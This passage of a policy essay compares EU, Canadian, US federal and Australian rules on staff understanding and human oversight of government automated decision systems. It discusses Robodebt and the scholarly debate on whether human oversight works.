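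The memorandum also covers people who do not operate the system. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing it must review its impact assessment, and the reviewer's comments must reach the official who accepts the risk and signs for it. Robodebt might have gone differently if someone had been required to read the lawyers' doubts and sign for the risk. But the reviewer works for the same agency and may know that its leaders want the system to go ahead.

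Frontline staff get less help. OMB requires agencies to offer end users a way to give feedback, "where appropriate", and to use it in decisions about the AI. It does not require anyone to answer a particular warning, which was the problem Taylor faced.

Agencies had a year to document that they followed these practices, and must stop using a high-impact AI function that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency normally has to publish a summary of it. The memorandum does not bind state or county agencies, so it would not have protected people in Arkansas or Allegheny County.

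### Advice and disclosure in Australia

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* advises agencies to bring policy, legal, technical and service staff together when they design a system, and to keep records that let someone reconstruct a decision. Agencies do not have to follow this advice. The first edition came out in 2007, eight years before Robodebt began.

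Other rules determine who is legally responsible. Officials who want a bill to allow automated decisions must nominate a natural person, by position or title, to bear ultimate responsibility for them, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). The person is usually the minister or someone as senior as the department's Secretary, and the law typically treats the program's decision as that person's own. In an earlier edition, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) also said that legislation must specify who can arrange to use the automated system and usually specifies who controls it.

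A claimant therefore has someone to hold responsible. But an Act can make a Secretary legally responsible for hundreds of thousands of decisions without ensuring that she understands the program that makes them. She depends on her staff to tell her what it does, as Kathryn Campbell did.

Australia's freedom of information law also requires agencies to publish details of their decision-making powers and the rules they use. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions, and it reported the results in January 2026. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reported that only four disclosed that they automated decisions. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them at all. No agency had published a policy on when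 and how it automated decisions.

The four agencies that disclosed their use of automation included the health department, which runs the aged-care tool, and Services Australia, which was responsible for the job-seeker penalties. Evidently an agency can be among the most open about using automation without understanding how its system fits the law. People could read on an agency's website that a computer made certain decisions and still not know that it had skipped a step required by parliament.

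Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will also have to update their privacy policies by 10 December 2026 to disclose any decisions that significantly affect people and that software makes or heavily influences, as Mondaq explains. In July 2026 the government announced a move to regulate automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Attorney-General's Department is leading work on a framework for the whole government, which IDM reported would include clear safeguards and require agencies to be more open about automation. The framework could eventually require agencies to train staff or let them intervene, but until then it gives caseworkers no new power.

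### Who has to know what

Most of these duties fall on an agency or supplier. The table lists each one beside the role whose work it affects most. The EU duties on overseers and maintainers apply only to high-risk AI, and not before December 2027. The Canadian column is based on the 2023 text.

| Role | European Union | Canada | United States, federal | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline worker | Support for AI literacy | Documentation or courses, depending on level | Periodic training in the particular system | Advice only |
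| Overseer | Competence, training, authority and support | Makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Advice only |
| Technical maintainer | Design that people can oversee | Tests for bias and other unfair effects | Tests before launch and continued monitoring | Advice only |
| Policy owner | Use that follows the provider's instructions | Impact assessment, and checks against legislation | Impact assessment, signed by whoever accepts the risk | Publication of decision-making powers and rules |
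| Agency head | No personal duty to understand the system | Approval of level III systems | Appointment of a Chief AI Officer with significant expertise | Often the legal decision-maker |

Australian bills usually assign responsibility to a minister or senior official, while the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wants trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept risks. The Australian approach makes it harder for a minister to blame a junior official. The American approach is more likely to give responsibility to someone who understands the system, though she may lack the power to resist a superior who wants it launched. It would be better to combine the two, with a trained official signing a statement of what the system does and the agency head signing that she has read it.

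The table has no row for the agency's lawyers or the officials who write legislation. Canada requires consultation with them, and large American agencies must include legal counsel on their AI governance boards. But none of the rules described here clearly requires a lawyer to learn what the software does after an official presses a button, which DEWR's lawyers did not know when they changed "must" to "may".

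### Software that does not count as AI

An agency can avoid a duty to understand AI if it can say that its software isn't AI. The EU Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. The Act's preamble excludes systems that operate automatically using rules written solely by people. In the United States, OMB also excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on human-defined rules, but it says that a system that otherwise fits the definition counts as AI however simple it is.

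Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including rule-based systems. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision.

If agencies in these jurisdictions had used the three Australian systems, the definitions would probably have applied as follows:

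| System | EU AI Act | US memorandum | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | No | No | Yes |
| Job-seeker penalties | No | No | Yes |
| Aged-care funding levels | Probably | Probably | Yes |

Robodebt and the job-seeker software, two of the most harmful systems in this account, followed rules that people had written and inferred nothing from data, so the EU and American training duties would not have covered them. The aged-care tool is probably covered because its third layer uses weights fitted to data, even though the health department insists it is not AI. An agency could still dispute this coverage, and its staff would have a weaker claim to training during the dispute.

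The EU's definition of AI covers more than machine learning. The Omnibus lists symbolic AI and expert systems among the AI technologies for the bodies that certify products. A program that reasons from coded medical knowledge to reach a diagnosis could therefore count as AI. But the list classifies systems that already meet the definition, so it does not bring a benefit calculator under that definition.

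Canada's definition is wide, but the 2023 directive applied only to systems that departments developed or procured after 1 April 2020, which exempted older software. The Dutch child benefit agency and DEWR had lost track of their own rules in old rule-based programs, so exempting old software leaves out some of the systems that most need a review.

The size of the possible harm is a better reason to require understanding than the technique that produced the result. Canada's levels place almost no requirements on systems with little impact, so a broad definition need not make agencies spend a great deal of money on training and peer review for harmless spreadsheet formulas. A narrow definition might still do some good if it pushed agencies towards hand-written rules, which are usually easier to read.

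The GDPR and the Australian disclosure rules apply whether or not a system uses AI. The Australian information commissioner asked agencies to disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning. One agency in the review declared that it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. These could both be true, because an automatic fee calculator need not use AI. In Europe, because the laws use different definitions, someone refused a benefit through a simple automated calculation may have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, but Article 4 of the AI Act does not require the agency to train the employee who has to give it.

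### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Even a law that covered every system could fail if people can't do what it requires. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without any human, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

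Green first objected that the evidence shows people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and often cannot tell the difference. His second objection was that the policies do harm by legitimising faulty algorithms. A legislature that would never let a flawed model decide who receives a benefit may accept it if an official has to approve the result. The agency can then present the official as a safeguard and blame her for errors that came from the model and that she had no realistic way of finding.

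He proposed shifting the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public could then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval.

The experiments in the previous section support much of the first objection. Los Angeles caseworkers could barely tell a good chatbot from a bad one. But Green's evidence does not show that people always fail. Allegheny screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, and the Colorado child-protection teams seem to have protected children better with a score they could ignore. These cases fit his proposal fairly well, since the Colorado trial is the kind of evidence he wants an agency to produce, but they weaken any general claim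 that a human overseer is only for show.

Other scholars defend oversight on different grounds. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that besides correcting errors, a person in an automated process can explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility for it. They want lawmakers to specify which of these roles they intend the person to fill, and to regulate the person and the machine together. This partly answers Green, because someone who is bad at spotting wrong scores might still be good at listening to a distressed claimant, though it would be misleading to call that person a check on the algorithm.

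*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Baum and colleagues, sets out four conditions for an overseer to be effective. She must be able to affect the outcome, have access to the relevant facts, control her own conduct, and intend to do the job properly. The aged-care assessors could not affect the outcome, and the Dutch childcare-benefit officials lacked access to the relevant facts. The conditions are useful because an agency can check them before launch, but Green's worry that it will tick them off without testing anyone still applies.

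*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) comes closest to a compromise. Laux accepts that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutional safeguards against both, such as collective decisions, limited terms and outside review. Green would first make the agency prove that it should use the system.

Green is right that the burden of proof should be on agencies to show that human oversight works. Article 14 lists what an overseer should be able to do, but an agency could appoint someone without ever finding out whether she can do it. The agency could test her by mixing fifty results with known errors, along with correct ones, into her normal queue, then counting how many errors she catches and how many correct results she rejects. It should not describe her as a safeguard if she catches only five of the fifty errors.

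His second stage, public approval, is a less convincing remedy for the failures described here. Legislators approved both the Australian change from "must" to "may" and the Arkansas home-care formula. Public approval is only as good as the information the agency supplies. In the worst cases the agency did not understand its own system, so independent testers would have to examine the software before any vote.

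### Whether the duties have changed anything

There is very little evidence that any of these duties has improved decisions. Europe's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Article 4 applied in its stronger form for almost eighteen months. The regulation that weakened it cites evidence about compliance costs but none about what staff had learned.

Canada has the longest experience, since its directive dates from 2019. During an earlier review, people consulted by the government asked it to examine how effective the existing requirements were, create a public register of systems and strengthen oversight, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*. Published impact assessments show that departments filled in the questionnaire, which is some change in practice, but they cannot show whether training later helped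 a caseworker catch an error.

American agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards for high-impact AI. Their records may soon show how many operators attended a course. The memorandum requires agencies to monitor how well the AI performs, and it would be useful to also record how often trained operators correctly overrule it.

The clearest measurement of any of these duties comes from Australia's information commissioner, who found that 19 of 23 agencies did not disclose whether they used automation they had authority to use. The commissioner is now updating the official guidelines, so repeating the search in 2027 would show whether clearer instructions help. It would still test only what agencies publish, which is easier to change than what their staff know.

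Courts have had more visible effects, but mostly on what agencies tell claimants, as with the lists of changed answers in Arkansas.

Under the EU's new timetable, new high-risk benefit systems will need competent overseers from December 2027, while many older ones will have until August 2030. Researchers could use this gap to study whether the law works by giving overseers in both groups the same test with planted errors in 2027 and again in 2029. If it works, the first group should improve more. The groups would differ in other ways, because agencies choose when to replace their software, but testing the same people twice would account for some of those differences.
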